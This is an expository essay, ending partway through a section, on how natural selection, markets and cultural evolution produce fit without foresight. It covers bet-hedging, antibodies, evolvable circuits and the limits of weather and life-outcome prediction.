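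Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (2008) that one population had begun to use the citrate by generation 31,500, after about fifteen years. The other eleven had not, although each had gone through billions of mutations. The mutation may have been extremely rare, or it may have been an ordinary one that worked only in bacteria that already had certain other mutations.

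The laboratory had frozen samples at intervals, so the team could restart the population's evolution from different points. If the mutation was simply rare, the starting point should not have mattered. They found no citrate-users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them again, but rarely. By about generation 20,000, something had changed that made citrate use easier to evolve.

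In 2012 Blount and colleagues identified the decisive mutation. The bacteria already had a gene for carrying citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. An accidental duplication put a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. The first bacteria to use citrate did so poorly, and further mutations improved their ability.

At least one of the preparatory steps had nothing to do with citrate. In 2015 Erik Quandt and colleagues found an earlier mutation in a gene called *gltA* that helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of growing on glucose. It also helped the first weak citrate-users avoid dying out. A planner might have installed the mutation to make citrate use possible, but selection kept it because it helped with acetate. Once citrate use had improved, the mutation became a disadvantage, and later mutations reversed its effect.

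Researchers still dispute how rare the innovation was. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported in 2016 that they could get *E. coli* to evolve citrate use within 100 generations by keeping the bacteria for longer in conditions where citrate was the main food left. They concluded that the long wait resulted from Lenski's conditions and was not evidence of a rare historical accident. They are right that the daily transfers gave cells that used citrate poorly little time to benefit from it. But this doesn't explain why later samples succeeded and earlier ones failed under the same transfers. The replays are good evidence that history mattered in Lenski's experiment, but weak evidence about how hard it is for *E. coli* to evolve citrate use in general.

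### Old parts with new uses

Biologists used to call a feature like the *gltA* mutation a "preadaptation". Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba disliked the word because it suggests that the feature was meant for its later use. In *Exaptation—A Missing Term in the Science of Form* (1982), they proposed *exaptation* for a useful feature that selection did not build for its present role. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept small dinosaurs warm before any animal flew with them. Another example is the gaps between the bones of a baby's skull. They let the head squeeze through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles have them too, even though they hatch from eggs.

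One difficulty with the term "exaptation" is that almost every feature once had a different role. Once feathers helped with flight, selection reshaped them for flying, so whether a modern wing feather counts as an exaptation or an adaptation depends on how far back we look. The term is still useful here because it describes another way a feature can suit a condition before the lineage meets it. A feature can be useful in one role and turn out to suit another. The match is a coincidence at first, and selection then improves it.

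Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer foresees the product, has materials and tools prepared for it and, if good enough, gets close to the best that current technology allows. The tinkerer makes something workable using only leftovers, such as string, bits of wood and old cardboard, each of which "might well be of some use". Selection likewise reworks existing parts. Lungs, for example, probably began as pouches of the gut in fish that swallowed air.

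The contrast with engineers is too sharp. Morange (2013), in *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, points out that biologists who engineer new organisms rely heavily on selection to make their designs work. Most engineers also start from existing parts. But unlike natural selection, they can accept a worse machine for a while because they expect a better one later.

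### What a planner could have avoided

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, contrasts design with selection in his essay *An Alien God*. A person who designs a toaster doesn't include one part to get electricity to the coils and another to keep it away from them. Yet foxes are good at catching rabbits, and rabbits are good at escaping foxes. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits, with no single process designing both. An old elephant starves when its last teeth wear out. It will not breed again, so a kind planner could give it a painless death without harming the species, but selection does not favour the change for the same reason.

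Taste is his example of a trait that fits past conditions. A sensible designer would have made food taste better the more the body needed it, so that lettuce would be delicious to someone overweight and short of vitamins. Our ancestors were so reliably short of calories that a simple liking for rich food was enough, and that liking remains where food is plentiful.

Faults can also persist because every route to a better design passes through a worse one. In the human eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the nerves lie behind those cells. Yudkowsky observes that an engineer could move all the parts at once, while a half-reversed retina would leave an animal blind. Kristian Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that certain cells carry light through the nerve layer like optical fibres, so the fault may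 be smaller than it looks, although these cells don't remove the blind spot.

Selection is also very wasteful. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, since most die out by chance while they are still rare. In the virus experiment, 29 of the 87 cultures had no bacterium with the right mutation, so the virus killed all of the roughly 240 million bacteria in each. Bacteria survived in the other cultures only because the mutation had arisen there by chance.

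A lineage can also adapt in a way that it can't reverse in time when conditions change. The ancestors of the dodo flew to Mauritius, where no mammals hunted them, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. This saved energy and suited the conditions the birds had met so far. Dutch sailors landed in 1598, pigs and rats later followed, and the dodo was extinct within about a century.

Slower change can be just as deadly if it doesn't stop. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled this in 1993 using a trait whose best value keeps moving, while selection moves the population part of the way towards it each generation. Suppose the trait is the temperature an animal is suited to, and selection closes 5 per cent of the gap each generation. If the climate warms by 0.1°C per generation, the gap settles at about 2°C, because 5 per cent of 2 is 0.1. At 0.5°C per generation, the gap grows towards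 10°C. Animals that fail to breed when they are more than 5°C out will survive the first climate and die out in the second, although selection closes the same share of the gap in both. Foresight would help here, because a breeder who knew the trend could select for next century's temperature.

Jacob quotes an estimate that some 500 million animal species have become extinct, compared with a few million alive today. Some of the extinct species disappeared by evolving into later ones, but the figure still gives an idea of how seldom a good fit lasts.

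These are drawbacks only in comparison with a planner who could have avoided them, and the first animals had no such planner. Designers can plan, so they have to decide how much failure to accept in exchange for not having to predict.

### Firms that run out of petrol

The economist Armen Alchian applied the same reasoning to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses eventually close, whatever their owners were thinking. Economists usually assumed that firms choose whatever will bring the greatest profit, but Alchian objected that nobody can do this under uncertainty, because each choice could lead to many different profits.

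Alchian imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. After a while the only cars still moving will be on that road, and an observer might admire their drivers' judgement. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic will change even though no driver has learned anything. Alchian compared imitation to inheritance, innovation to mutation and positive profits to survival.

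The analogy explains how an industry can suit its market better than anyone in it understands the market. It depends on conditions that Alchian partly recognised. A firm that improves by trial and error has to be able to tell success from failure, and must not go bankrupt before it finds a better method. If the market changes too quickly, past success is a poor guide. The economist Sidney Winter later added that profitable firms have to keep doing whatever made them profitable. If a firm makes money by luck and then changes its methods, selection has nothing stable to act on.

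Jacob thought that attempts to extend natural selection to culture and society would fail, because each level has its own rules. Edith Penrose objected more specifically in 1952 that people who run firms, unlike animals in the biological analogy, have purposes and try to alter their surroundings. This is a good argument against treating managers as random mutations, but it does not refute Alchian's main point, since purposeful people can still be wrong about what will sell, and the market removes many of those who are.

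### A wheel that nobody quite understood

Designs can improve in a similar way without anyone going out of business. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to place the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Weights near the centre make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

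The students worked in chains of five, with 14 chains in each of two versions of the experiment. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to about 146 for the fifth, fairly close to the maximum of about 154. The experimenters also showed students pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster. Later students were no better at this than earlier ones, even though their wheels were much better.

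In the second version, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The theories did not improve understanding overall. Most covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited such a theory tended to learn about that factor and overlook the other. A partial explanation can therefore reduce the variety available for selection.

François Osiurak and colleagues disagreed in *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding increased along with speed. In their view, people improve tools by reasoning about how physical things behave, including the designs they get from others. Evidence from outside the laboratory falls between the two positions. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) questioned Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania and found that they understood some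 of the mechanical principles behind their bows but not others.

The conflict over understanding is unresolved, but the designs improved in both wheel experiments. The original result shows that people can improve a design beyond what they can explain. It doesn't show that thinking was unnecessary, because the students did not move the weights at random, and a person can have a useful hunch without being able to answer questions about other wheels.

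It was also an unusually favourable setting for selection. A bad wheel wasted only one attempt, the result came at once, and speed was easy to measure. Above all, every student used the same track. The best arrangement is a compromise between a good start and an easily turned wheel, which could differ on a longer or steeper slope. Someone who understood both factors could work out which way to move the weights before trying the new track, while someone who had only inherited a fast wheel would have to start testing again.

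## Can a lineage be prepared for conditions it has never met?

A lineage in a new environment is much like a student who inherits a fast wheel and then gets a different track, because the traits it inherited may not suit the new conditions. Yet organisms can cope with conditions they didn't predict. Desert plants survive droughts that come without warning, and a rabbit can make antibodies against a chemical invented last week.

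### Seeds that stay in the ground

Many desert plants are annuals, which grow from seed, produce new seeds and die within one season. If the rains fail, a plant that has germinated usually dies before producing any seeds. A plant whose seeds all germinated together could therefore lose every descendant in one bad year. But dormant seeds slowly die too, so a plant whose seeds never germinated would also leave no descendants.

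Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out the best compromise for an annual plant when some of its seeds germinate each year and the rest stay in the soil, where a certain proportion die. The best fraction to germinate depends on how often good years come, how many seeds a plant produces in them, and how well dormant seeds survive. If plants produce very many seeds in good years, the best fraction is close to the probability of a good year. Keeping some seeds dormant is an example of *hedging*, or spreading effort over several possible conditions so that none of them is ruinous.

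Ten years earlier, an engineer had found much the same rule for gamblers. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private wire while people are still taking bets at even money. Suppose the wire is noisy and only nine out of ten results are right. Staking everything on every game gives the highest average winnings, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. A gambler who keeps doing it is certain to go broke when the wire is eventually wrong. Kelly showed that the fixed split that does best in the long run is, in effect, to put 90 per cent of the money on the team the wire reports as the winner and 10 per cent on the other.

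The rule depends on reinvestment. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but won't let him bet his winnings. This gambler can never lose more than that week's dollar, so he should put all of it on the team more likely to win. Seeds are like the first gambler's money, because next year's seeds can only come from this year's survivors.

It also matters whether a danger strikes all individuals at once, as Donaldson-Matasci points out in *The fitness value of information in an uncertain environment*. If mice eat a fifth of the seeds every year, the other four-fifths survive, and selection favours whichever plants have the most offspring on average. A drought that kills every seedling one year in five has the same average effect on seedlings, but a lineage with no seeds left in the soil won't survive it.

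### What a forecast is worth

We can calculate what a lineage loses by lacking information about the coming weather. Suppose that three years in four are wet, at random, and that each seed has to develop before the weather arrives in one of two ways, one suited to wet years and the other to dry ones. Real desert seeds prepare for a dry year by staying dormant. A seed leaves four offspring if its preparation is right and none otherwise.

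| Seeds prepared for a wet year | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Growth over three wet years and one dry | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | ×2 | ×16 | 1.00 |
| 75% | ×3 | ×1 | ×27 | 1.19 |
| 90% | ×3.6 | ×0.4 | ×18.7 | 1.06 |
| 100% | ×4 | ×0 | extinct | none |
| All or none, with perfect foresight | ×4 | ×4 | ×256 | 2.00 |

Preparing every seed for wet years gives the highest average in any single year, three offspring per seed compared with two and a half for the 75–25 split. But a single dry year would leave the lineage with no seeds, and it has only about a 6 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years.

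If *x* is the share of seeds prepared for wet years, the long-run number of doublings a year is 0.75 log₂(4*x*) + 0.25 log₂(4(1 − *x*)). This is highest when 0.75/*x* = 0.25/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.75. The best split doesn't depend on the number of offspring, so it would be the same if well-prepared seeds left four offspring in wet years and only two in dry ones.

Perfect foresight would add 0.81 doublings a year to the best split. This figure is the *entropy* of the weather, a measure of how uncertain it is. Entropy is the sum of each probability times its base-two logarithm, with the sign changed, which here is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits. It would be zero if every year were wet, and one bit if wet and dry years were equally likely.

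Now suppose the seeds can detect a cue, such as early spring rain, that is right in 90 per cent of wet years and 90 per cent of dry ones. The cue indicates a wet year 70 per cent of the time, and about 96 per cent of those years turn out wet. It indicates a dry year the other 30 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of those years turn out dry. The lineage does best if the share of seeds preparing for each kind of year matches these percentages, with about 96 per cent preparing for a wet year when the cue indicates one and 75 per cent preparing for a dry year when it indicates one.

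The remaining entropy is 0.22 bits after a wet signal and 0.81 after a dry one, or 0.40 on average. The *mutual information* between the cue and the weather is the average amount by which the cue reduces the entropy, here 0.81 − 0.40 = 0.41 bits. Growth rises by exactly the same amount, from 1.19 to 1.60 doublings a year. A dry signal leaves as much uncertainty as there was before, but it is still useful because it reverses the odds.

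Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) proved in *The fitness value of information* that a cue's fitness value equals the mutual information between the cue and the weather whenever the lineage can effectively match its bets to the probabilities, both with the cue and without it. Otherwise, the mutual information is an upper limit on the cue's value. They found this surprising because mutual information doesn't depend on how much each kind of weather matters to the plant.

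The entropy is an upper limit on the value of a forecast, and the real value can be well below it. In one of their examples, a plant with the right preparation leaves five offspring in a wet year and three in a dry one, while a plant with the wrong preparation leaves one. Hedging then helps only if the probability of a wet year is between 1/7 and 5/7. If three years in four are wet, the best plan is to prepare every seed for a wet year. A perfect forecast would then add only about 0.40 doublings a year, about half the entropy.

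Hedging works without a forecast of next year's weather, but the split has to suit the probabilities. If wet years became one in four and the plants kept to the old split, growth would fall from 1.19 to 0.40 doublings a year. This matters for real plants as the climate changes. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) presents research by William Cuello and colleagues on how shifting rainfall affects the best germination strategy for desert annuals. Hedging also gives no protection against a kind of year that none of the seeds are prepared for. In the example, a fire that killed both kinds of seed would end the lineage, whatever the split.

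### Do real organisms hedge?

The Desert Laboratory in Tucson, Arizona, has compared the germination of local annuals with 21 years of data on how their reproduction varies with rainfall. In species that are more sensitive to rainfall, a smaller fraction of seeds germinates, as the theory predicts. Ecologists also calculated the best germination strategies for twelve Sonoran Desert annuals and found that the plants' actual behaviour was similar. But fifteen years of monitoring twenty populations of *Clarkia xantiana*, a Californian wildflower, did not produce consistent evidence of hedging.

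It is hard to be sure that any particular plant is hedging. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* points out that variety in a population may come from genetic differences rather than from identical genes producing different results at random. Donaldson-Matasci and her co-authors add that seeds may be responding to a cue that researchers haven't noticed.

A few cells in a colony of genetically identical *E. coli* grow very slowly, and these tend to survive antibiotics that kill the rest. In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues filmed individual cells and found that the survivors had been growing slowly before the antibiotic arrived. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) noted that no experiment had yet shown that real bacteria hedge in this way as well as theory allows.

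Bacteria can also use cues to prepare for what usually comes next. *E. coli* passing through the gut usually meets the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2009 that lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not do the same for lactose. After 500 generations in a laboratory with lactose but no maltose, the bacteria had largely lost this early response, which was useful only when lactose predicted maltose.

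### Antibodies made before anyone needs them

Seeds can hedge only between conditions that their development already provides for, whereas antibodies can bind to new chemicals. Early in the twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner injected rabbits with proteins to which he had attached synthetic chemicals. The rabbits' antibodies could distinguish chemicals that differed only in the position of a few atoms.

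In Linus Pauling's 1940 version of the template theory, all antibodies were made from the same chain, which could fold in many ways and took its final shape around whatever molecule was present. This doesn't easily explain why the body usually responds faster and more strongly to a repeat infection, sometimes decades later, when the template should be gone. Nor does it easily explain why the body normally makes no harmful antibodies against its own molecules, which should have worked as templates just as well.

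Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed clonal selection in 1957, building on Jerne's idea that the variety comes first. (David Talmage suggested something similar in the same year.) In the modern form of the theory:

1. The body continually makes white blood cells called B cells, each carrying one kind of antibody on its surface. The kind varies at random from cell to cell.
2. Many cells that bind strongly to the body's own molecules die or become inactive before they mature.
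3. When a foreign molecule enters, it binds to the few cells whose antibodies happen to fit it.
4. Those cells divide, usually with help from other immune cells, and many of their descendants release the antibody in large quantities. These descendants are the clone.
5. Some of the clone survive for years, so the next response is faster.

In 1958, Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg found early evidence against the idea that molecules instruct cells which antibodies to make. They exposed rats to two strains of bacteria and tested individual cells. Some cells made antibodies against one strain and some against the other, but none made both. If molecules instructed cells, a cell exposed to both strains should have been able to make both antibodies.

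Better evidence against instruction came in 1964, when Edgar Haber unfolded antibody fragments and let them refold without the molecule they had been made against. The fragments regained their ability to bind to it, so the chain itself had determined their shape, without a mould.

In 1969 Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt tested whether the right cells exist beforehand. They mixed mouse cells with a bacterial protein so radioactive that it would kill any cell that bound to it. They put the cells into mice whose own immune cells they had disabled. These mice could not respond properly to that protein, but they could still respond to a different one. The cells needed for the response had already been there, like the resistant bacteria in Luria's cultures.

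This left unexplained how a limited number of genes could produce so many antibodies. Susumu Tonegawa and Nobumichi Hozumi showed in 1976 that developing B cells cut and rejoin their antibody genes. A human cell makes one part of the antibody by joining one of roughly 40 segments of one type, one of 23 of another and one of 6 of a third, which gives 5,520 combinations. The other part has about 320 combinations, which brings the total to nearly 1.8 million. The cell also adds and removes DNA letters at random where the segments join, which raises the number of possible antibodies into the billions or beyond. After a B cell starts dividing in response to an invader, its antibody genes mutate about a million times faster than normal, and the descendants that bind best are more likely to survive, so later antibodies usually bind better.

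Selection produces the fit here, but most of the failures are cells, so the animal can survive them. The process is still wasteful, because about two-thirds of the random joins shift the rest of the gene out of its reading frame and make it useless, and most of the cells that mature die without meeting a molecule that fits.

The immune system therefore needs no list of future invaders. It does depend on an invader having a surface that an antibody can bind, differing from the body's own molecules, and leaving the animal alive for the week or so that a clone takes to grow. Tetanus can fail the last condition because its toxin is so powerful that a fatal amount can be too small to provoke a useful immune response, and people who recover still need the vaccine.

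### Circuits with changing tasks

A lineage could also be better prepared for new conditions if its random mutations tended to produce useful inherited changes. Biologists call this capacity *evolvability*. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart proposed that animals are quite evolvable because of how their bodies develop. When a mutation changes the size of a finch's beak, for example, the bone, blood vessels and nerves grow to match, so the bird doesn't need a separate mutation for each.

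Selection cannot favour a feature for benefits that have not arrived yet, so it isn't obvious how it could produce this capacity. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, investigated the problem by simulating the evolution of logic circuits. Each circuit consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. A string of bits, the circuit's genome, specified the wiring. A circuit had four inputs and one output, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right answer.

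In the first task, the output had to be 1 if the first two inputs differed or if the last two did. Some populations had this task throughout. For others, the experimenters changed the task every 20 generations by replacing "differ" with "match" for one of the pairs, or changing it back. The runs lasted 100,000 generations.

After a few thousand generations, populations whose task kept changing could often adapt to a switch within one generation. They needed only one or two mutations, although each switch changed the right answer for half of the inputs. Populations that had always had the same task took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a different one, and needed about five times as many mutations.

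That comparison only shows that the first group could return to tasks it had met before. Parter and colleagues therefore tried tasks that were new to both groups but still treated the inputs as two pairs, such as checking whether both inputs in a pair were 1. They started populations with equal numbers of circuits from each group. The descendants of circuits that had evolved under changing tasks took over in about 70 per cent of runs.

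On tasks chosen at random, without this division into pairs, each kind took over about half the time. The circuits had gained an advantage only on new tasks built the same way as the old ones.

This was because circuits with changing tasks had developed separate parts for each pair of inputs, so a mutation could alter one part without spoiling the others. A few positions in the genome acted as switches between versions of a part. These populations had less genetic variety than the ones with a fixed task. Their readiness for change came from each individual's structure, whereas the hedging plants and the immune system rely on variety among their seeds or cells.

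Parter and colleagues also simulated RNA molecules that had to fold into particular shapes. Molecules that had evolved with changing target shapes won about 68 per cent of contests when the new target combined familiar parts in a new way, but had no clear advantage when one part was new.

The adaptable circuits usually contained more gates than they needed for the current task. When the experimenters stopped changing the task and slightly favoured smaller circuits, adaptability declined within a few tens of generations.

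### Three insects out of eight

Changing conditions don't always have this effect. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) compared the problem to over-fitting in machine learning, where a system fits its examples so closely that it learns their accidental details and does worse on new cases.

Researchers simulated a network of genes that turn one another up or down as an embryo develops into an adult. They drew the adults as insects with features such as antennae, wings and a tail, each of which could be present or absent. The whole family had eight combinations of features, but selection favoured only three, one after another in repeated cycles. They then started the network from random states, without selection, to see which kinds of adult it tended to produce.

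The result depended heavily on how often the favoured insect changed. When it changed every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first insect. At 40,000 generations, the network could produce all three, and occasionally three other members of the family that selection had never favoured. But it did not produce the whole family at any speed. In a run with a similar speed, the network's match to the whole family improved at first and then got worse, while its match to the three selected insects kept improving.

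Kouvaris and colleagues then added a small penalty for every connection between genes. The network now produced all eight insects, including one it could not produce without the penalty. Penalising strong connections, or adding random noise to the targets, helped much less.

The penalty on connections worked because it removed those that reflected which insects happened to be selected. Suppose that two of the three selected insects have both forewings and a tail. A connection between the genes for these features helps a little when selection favours either of those insects, but it makes an insect with forewings and no tail harder to produce. The connections within a single wing are useful for every insect that has wings. If each connection carries a penalty, those within the wing are worth keeping, but the one between wing and tail may not be. Selection removes it because of the immediate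 penalty, and the wider range of possible offspring is a side effect.

This is a good answer to the worry that evolvability requires selection to look ahead, because fitness in the simulation depended only on the current target and the current penalty for connections. It is less clear how often the answer applies in nature. Making the proteins that control genes does use up a cell's resources, but the experimenters chose the size of the penalty, and when they set it too high, the network learned nothing useful about its past environments. They also chose features that varied independently. If insects with forewings needed a tail for balance, a network that varied wings and tails independently would produce many insects that could not fly. A preference for few connections is therefore an assumption about the environment, and mathematicians have proved that no such assumption helps on average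 across all possible problems.

### Does size help?

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, applies to evolution a more recent finding from machine learning, that systems with a very large number of adjustable parameters often generalise better in practice than small ones. An animal that generalises, for example, might recognise what snakes have in common and so avoid a species it has never seen. Older theory suggested that such large systems would instead memorise their examples, like an animal that recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake. Frank argues that natural selection is itself a learning algorithm, so lineages with more complex gene regulation should find general solutions more easily. He suggests that this may have been one of the main driving forces in the history of life.

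The proposal may be compatible with the insect simulation, even though fewer connections worked better there, because a system can have many adjustable parts and still settle on a simple pattern. The training method seems to favour such patterns in large artificial networks. Frank's explanation requires selection to do something similar in large genomes, and whether it does is an empirical question. Bacteria complicate his explanation because they adapt quickly with small genomes. They don't refute it, since their speed may come from their enormous numbers rather than an ability to generalise, but they do make fast adaptation alone poor evidence for it.

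### Whether to call it foresight

Kouvaris and colleagues write that selection can "anticipate" new situations. They put the word in quotation marks, but there is a reasonable case for dropping them. A weather forecaster also has only past observations to work from, and we still call a forecast foresight. If a circuit's wiring contains information about how tasks divide into parts, and that information helps with the next task, it seems arbitrary not to call that foresight too.

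A forecaster can also do two things that evolution cannot do unless it has first produced an animal capable of them. One is to act on news of a change before it happens. Someone who hears that a dam will be built downstream can move a house before the valley has ever flooded, but a population of mice in the same valley cannot use the news and will start to adapt only after the water arrives. The other is to ask why a pattern has held and notice that the cause is about to disappear.

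If foresight means representing future conditions, the wiring hardly counts as foresight. It records past conditions, and that record will also be true of future conditions that have the same structure. The wiring can therefore prepare a lineage for that structure, as foresight would, without foreseeing any particular task.

This works only if past and future conditions share structure and selection has adapted the lineage to that structure. In the circuits, the tasks changed but the inputs were always divided into the same pairs. When Parter and colleagues made the tasks vary at random, the populations usually found no good way to adapt quickly to them all. In a few cases, they could return quickly to old tasks but were still poor at new ones, so the ability to readapt to past environments does not necessarily prepare a lineage for a new one.

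The evidence for generalisation comes mainly from simulations like these, though real organisms seem to have some of the right features. In 2004 Arkhat Abzhanov and colleagues increased a single growth signal in chick embryos and got deeper, broader beaks, which suggests that one change can produce a coordinated result. But the experiment doesn't show that changing environments gave birds this kind of development. The geneticist Michael Lynch complained in 2007 that biologists often assume selection produced features such as modularity and evolvability without ruling out chance processes.

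Experiments with bacteria provide more direct evidence. Tarmo Ketola and colleagues reported in 2013 that bacteria that had evolved in fluctuating temperatures coped better with some unfamiliar stresses than bacteria that had evolved at a constant temperature. They may have become tougher in general, because a change in temperature has no obvious structure in common with a poison.

In 2025 Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey reported an experiment in which bacteria had to switch repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it. Lineages that failed to switch died out, and copies of successful ones replaced them. Eventually a lineage evolved a stretch of DNA in which the necessary mutations occurred up to 10,000 times as often as before. These mutations occurred whether or not the bacteria needed to switch. This is strong evidence that selection can make useful mutations more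 common in a real organism. But the bacteria were switching between two states that their ancestors had already needed, so the experiment showed that a lineage can be prepared for the return of past conditions, not for new ones.

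## How far ahead can the conditions of use be predicted?

People, unlike bacteria, can try to predict conditions that have never occurred. How far ahead they can do so reliably depends on the subject. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon next month. Someone choosing the size of a storage heater has to consider twenty years of winters, electricity prices, and inventions that might make the heater obsolete.

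Four obstacles limit prediction: small measurement errors that grow, the complexity of human lives, knowledge that nobody has yet, and possibilities that nobody has listed. Each needs separate treatment. Better instruments, for example, help with growing errors but not with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

### Why weather forecasts run out

Scientists understand the growth of small errors best, largely because of the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) considered two almost identical states of the atmosphere that obey the same laws but in time develop into completely different weather. If instruments can't distinguish the two states, a forecaster has no basis for choosing between the outcomes. Lorenz reported that in computer models small errors doubled every two to four days.

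Suppose a forecast begins with a typical temperature error of 1°C, the error doubles every three days, and at 8°C the forecast is no better than a guess. The error reaches 8°C after three doublings, or nine days. Halving the initial error allows one more doubling, which adds three days. Adding a month would take ten more doublings, so the measurements would have to be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as accurate. That would be extremely expensive, but in this calculation there is no absolute limit, because better measurements always extend the forecast.

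In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is an absolute limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because storms contain clouds and clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in a small eddy double much faster than errors in a storm, and they spread to the larger scales. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining error is in smaller eddies, where it grows faster. If each halving makes the remaining error grow twice as fast, the first adds 3½ days to the forecast, the second adds 1¾ days, and so on. Even endless halving could not extend the forecast beyond 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

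Lorenz estimated that errors in the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind in the large-scale weather. So even if observers measured the large scales perfectly, an error of roughly the 1°C in the calculation above would soon appear. Lorenz put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks.

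This conclusion comes from models, and Palmer points out that nobody has proved it from the equations of fluid motion. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasises results for the "5/3" spectrum, a distribution of energy that theorists associate with three-dimensional turbulence. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large weather patterns, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies, may often limit regional forecasts.

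### Thirty days, with hindsight

Meteorologists now also forecast with neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather. These networks match or beat physics-based models at forecasting up to two weeks ahead and need far less computing. One of them, GraphCast, seemed to exceed Lorenz's limit.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made small changes to the starting state, each calculated to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. When they adjusted a smaller set of 61 forecasts over a longer period, useful skill lasted 27½ days.

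Nobody can do this in real time, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, though they suggest that the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than Lorenz thought. The adjusted starting states might also improve forecasts by compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, on the fourth day.

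In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two networks' average improvements fell from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. Apparently, some of the earlier changes to the starting state had compensated for errors in GraphCast rather than made the description of the atmosphere more accurate.

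Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that tiny disturbances in neural weather models don't grow at the speed on which Lorenz's limit on prediction depends. They traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves forward one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it. Leaving out detail can therefore improve a forecast, probably because the network learns the average effect of small motions without following each one.

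Vonich and Hakim can fairly reply that they checked their forecasts against the real atmosphere, with all its small motions. But hindsight let them make up for disturbances that nobody could have measured at the start. The networks have improved forecasts within the two-week limit and reopened the argument about where that limit lies, but nobody can use them to predict the weather on a particular day next month. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also mention that such networks predict extremes poorly when their training data contains nothing similar, and those extremes are often the conditions a designer most needs to know about.

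### Fifteen-year-olds and their families

Human lives are hard to predict partly because many causes interact and researchers can measure only some of them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how much a very good survey could help predict them. The competition it reports, the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had collected information at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9 from parents, teachers and eventually the children.

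The organisers gave competitors data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each. Competitors had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers revealed these outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest for leaderboard and final scoring. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

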